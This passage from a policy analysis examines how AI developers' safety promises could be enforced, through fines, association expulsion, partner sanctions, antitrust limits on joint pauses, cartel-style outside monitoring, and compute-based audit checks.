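| Penalty | Size | Expected loss at a 0.3 chance | Chance needed to deter the breach |
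|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois fine, first violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois fine, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million | No chance is high enough |
| Expulsion from an association | $20 million | $6 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU fine at the 3% maximum, for a turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | $90 million | More than 17% |
| A partner ends business worth $500 million | $500 million | $150 million | More than 10% |

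A private partner can therefore deter a breach that the Illinois act cannot, even though the act has the force of law. The act would deter this breach at a 0.3 chance only if a court counted the breach as at least 57 separate violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each.

The Illinois fines may still be large enough to persuade developers to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest kind of AI audit costs roughly $300,000–$600,000, while a developer that never hires an auditor risks a fine of up to $1 million. The state would eventually notice that the developer had published no report, so detection is likely. The act can therefore make a basic audit cheaper than going without one, but its fines alone cannot make a developer delay a valuable product because of what the audit found.

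The two largest penalties in the table depend on someone being willing to impose them. If European officials settled for a tenth of the maximum fine, the expected loss would fall to $9 million. A partner that earns money from the developer may hesitate, as Visa did with Heartland. If the chance that the partner would act on a known breach were only one in ten, the expected loss would drop from $150 million to $15 million, well below the gain.

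### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the conditions under which companies' promises to regulate themselves lead to better compliance. They examined American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to self-policing.

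Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's own wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

A plausible explanation for the different findings on threats and surveillance is that a company facing punishment will promise almost anything to avoid it, whereas a company that volunteers is more likely to mean it, and regular inspections then remind its managers of the promise. The study did not assign promises or inspections at random, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiments. In one of those experiments, doubling inspections barely improved compliance, but the regulator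 rarely punished moderate polluters and the factories had not volunteered for anything.

The companies signed the accord voluntarily, which this evidence suggests is a good sign. But no American agency routinely inspects their safety controls, so they lack the close surveillance that was associated with keeping promises in Short and Toffel's sample. The results also suggest that a voluntary accord is least likely to reform the developer with the worst record.

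### When politics or business changes

Both state and membership enforcement have failed when the bodies responsible for them lost interest. Congress let the federal chemical security programme lapse, and in 2026 the nuclear regulator cut its inspections. The accountants' association stopped paying for reviews that its largest members disliked. A browser maker could also weaken its rules if strict ones began to drive users away.

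Having both private and public checks is useful partly because one can keep working when the other fails. For example, the chemical industry's security code continued after the federal programme ended. But the two are not fully independent, because fear of regulation is one of the main reasons industries police themselves. If AI developers became confident that Congress would neither regulate them nor let the states do so, they would have less reason to maintain a strict association.

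### Expelling a rival

Antitrust law makes it harder for an association to use its strongest penalty. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two nonmember securities firms in Texas, and refused to give the firms reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court treated the order as a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. Securities law required the exchange to police its members, which could excuse some boycotts, but the Court held that it could not excuse one imposed without notice or a chance to respond.

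*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave ordinary associations more freedom to expel members. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that such an expulsion can be automatically illegal only if the cooperative has market power or controls something that businesses need to compete. Otherwise a judge must weigh the expulsion's effects on competition. The lack of a hearing did not decide the case, because no statute had given the cooperative a duty to regulate its members.

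Under these rulings, an association takes the least legal risk when it expels a company that can do without it. Such a company would probably lose an antitrust case, but it also has little reason to fear expulsion. Expulsion is a strong threat to a company that cannot compete without membership, but the association may have to defend the expulsion in court. Written rules, stated reasons and an appeal would help the association show that it acted for safety, though they would not make every expulsion lawful.

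A partner that acts alone has more legal freedom, because a boycott requires an agreement. Google can remove a certificate authority without asking Apple or Mozilla, although a dominant company faces other limits on how it treats competitors. The accord's signatories include Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers need. Nvidia would be in a better legal position if it chose alone to sell only to developers with a satisfactory audit than if all six signatories agreed that it should stop supplying a competitor.

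### Sharing safety information and slowing down together

Under American antitrust law, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause in AI development could be condemned outright, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

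Felstead considers several versions of a pause. A developer that decides for itself to pause runs little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A formal pact between developers carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test everyone's models and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

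Courts may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead says a court might be more lenient towards an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside any transaction, but does not think a company's lawyers could rely on that.

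US authorities have been more relaxed about companies sharing safety information than about them coordinating on pace. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, said AI companies must not break the rules on collaboration and information sharing.

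The dispute grew in September, when Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it.

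Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical data about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a good model for sharing incident reports and weaknesses in AI models, but not necessarily for discussing release dates or the pace of development. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

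Favorable antitrust guidance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies largely on the executives' public replies to Amodei's 12 September essay. Public agreement with an essay is weaker evidence than a signed pact, but defending the case still costs money, and plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

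Existing statutes only partly protect such agreements, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach a defined level of danger, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. An association can more safely enforce promises that each member makes about its own conduct, such as securing its weights or reporting incidents. The accord's controls and audits are mostly of this kind.

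### What outsiders counted for a cartel

Developers that agreed to slow down would each want proof that the others had done so. Some European makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives used in plastics, had the same problem when they secretly fixed prices and divided sales among themselves. Each could profit by selling more than its quota while the others held back.

The cartel members hired AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) explains that a manufacturer that supervised the others risked being treated as the ringleader and so losing the chance of immunity if it later confessed. AC-Treuhand organised the meetings and monitored whether the members kept to their quotas and prices, according to K&L Gates' *CJEU Sends Clear Warning to "Cartel Facilitators"*. Eubelius' *General Court holds service provider liable for cartel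 infringement by its customers* (2014) adds that it collected sales data and passed them between the members. It also audited the figures that companies reported, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes.

The AC-Treuhand arrangement suggests that rivals with good reason to distrust each other will accept an outsider's count of their sales, even when they cannot go to court over a breach. It does not show how much cheating AC-Treuhand caught. The firm's task was fairly easy to define because invoices record sales and quotas are numerical. Each manufacturer also wanted an accurate count of the others' sales, whereas a company paying for an ordinary safety audit often prefers a favorable result.

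In 2009 the European Commission fined the companies involved a total of €173 million, including €348,000 for AC-Treuhand. The consultancy had been fined once before for helping a cartel, but only symbolically. The European Court of Justice upheld the 2009 decision in 2015. According to the Commission's statement in WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2015), the court found that the consultancy's service contract was itself an illegal agreement. An audit firm asked to monitor a slowdown among AI developers would therefore face its own legal risk, at least in Europe, although a court might treat a safety agreement differently from price-fixing.

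### AI promises that can be counted

An auditor can verify a promise more easily if it sets a number, a date or a yes-or-no condition. Most AI commitments have a part like this and a part that requires judgement.

| Commitment | What an auditor can count or confirm | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor by a deadline | The date of the contract | Whether the auditor is competent and independent |
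| Test each model before release | Which tests staff ran, and when | Whether the tests were hard enough |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | The time between discovery and report | Whether an unreported incident was serious |
| Protect model weights | Who has access, and who approved it | Whether a skilled thief could still get in |
| Fix faults that an audit finds | How many remain open | Whether the repairs work |
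| Limit the size of training runs | Chips, running time and electricity | Whether a smaller run could be just as dangerous |

The last commitment is the most like a sales quota. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second and would reach the Illinois threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. An auditor could compare the number of chips and their running time with electricity bills to see whether the developer had exceeded a limit. As with the list of access requests in a SOC 2 examination, the auditor would also have to check that no data centre was missing from the records.

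The amount of computation used in training may be the wrong number to check, even if it is easy to verify. Ansari points out that a developer can make up for less training by giving a model more computing power while people use it, for example by having it attempt a problem many times. In Ansari's example, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, which the same 20,000 chips could perform in about 28 hours.

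Auditors could also monitor how developers run their models after training. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting that use and found that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. But the methods are this close to ready only if the company cooperates, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that was running the model itself. AI companies could use such tools to prove their good conduct to each other sooner than inspectors could use them to catch someone determined to deceive them.

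A second qualified opinion is usually more useful than a more precise count for checking promises that depend on judgement, so auditing these promises requires technical evaluators as well as accountants.

### Where the state falls short

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, argues that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough for the most capable AI models and that governments will have to intervene. It also warns that governments could regulate too heavily, or too slowly for the pace of AI progress.

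Illinois will not require audits until 18 months after its governor signed the act, and AI systems could advance considerably in that time. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete unaided doubles about every four months. If that trend continued for 18 months, task length would double four and a half times, to about 23 times its starting value. Tam reports in *United States* that several federal bills would require independent audits, but that none had become law by late November 2026.

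Expertise is scarce for everyone, but government agencies usually pay less than the AI companies competing for the same people. An official who has the right to examine a model but lacks the skill to recognise a weak test will learn little from the examination. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the regulator had inspectors and full legal power but still failed to act on signs of corrosion.

The shortage makes governments depend on the industry they regulate. Utilities' engineers still write most of the grid's standards, and in Illinois each developer writes the framework that its auditor will apply. The 2023 paper's argument for government intervention also drew on the industry's knowledge, since three of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That does not make the argument wrong, and they supported rules that could restrict their own employers. But an agency that gets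 all its technical advice from developers may not realise when a standard is too easy to meet. It could reduce this dependence by paying independent evaluators itself and having them repeat some of the developers' tests.
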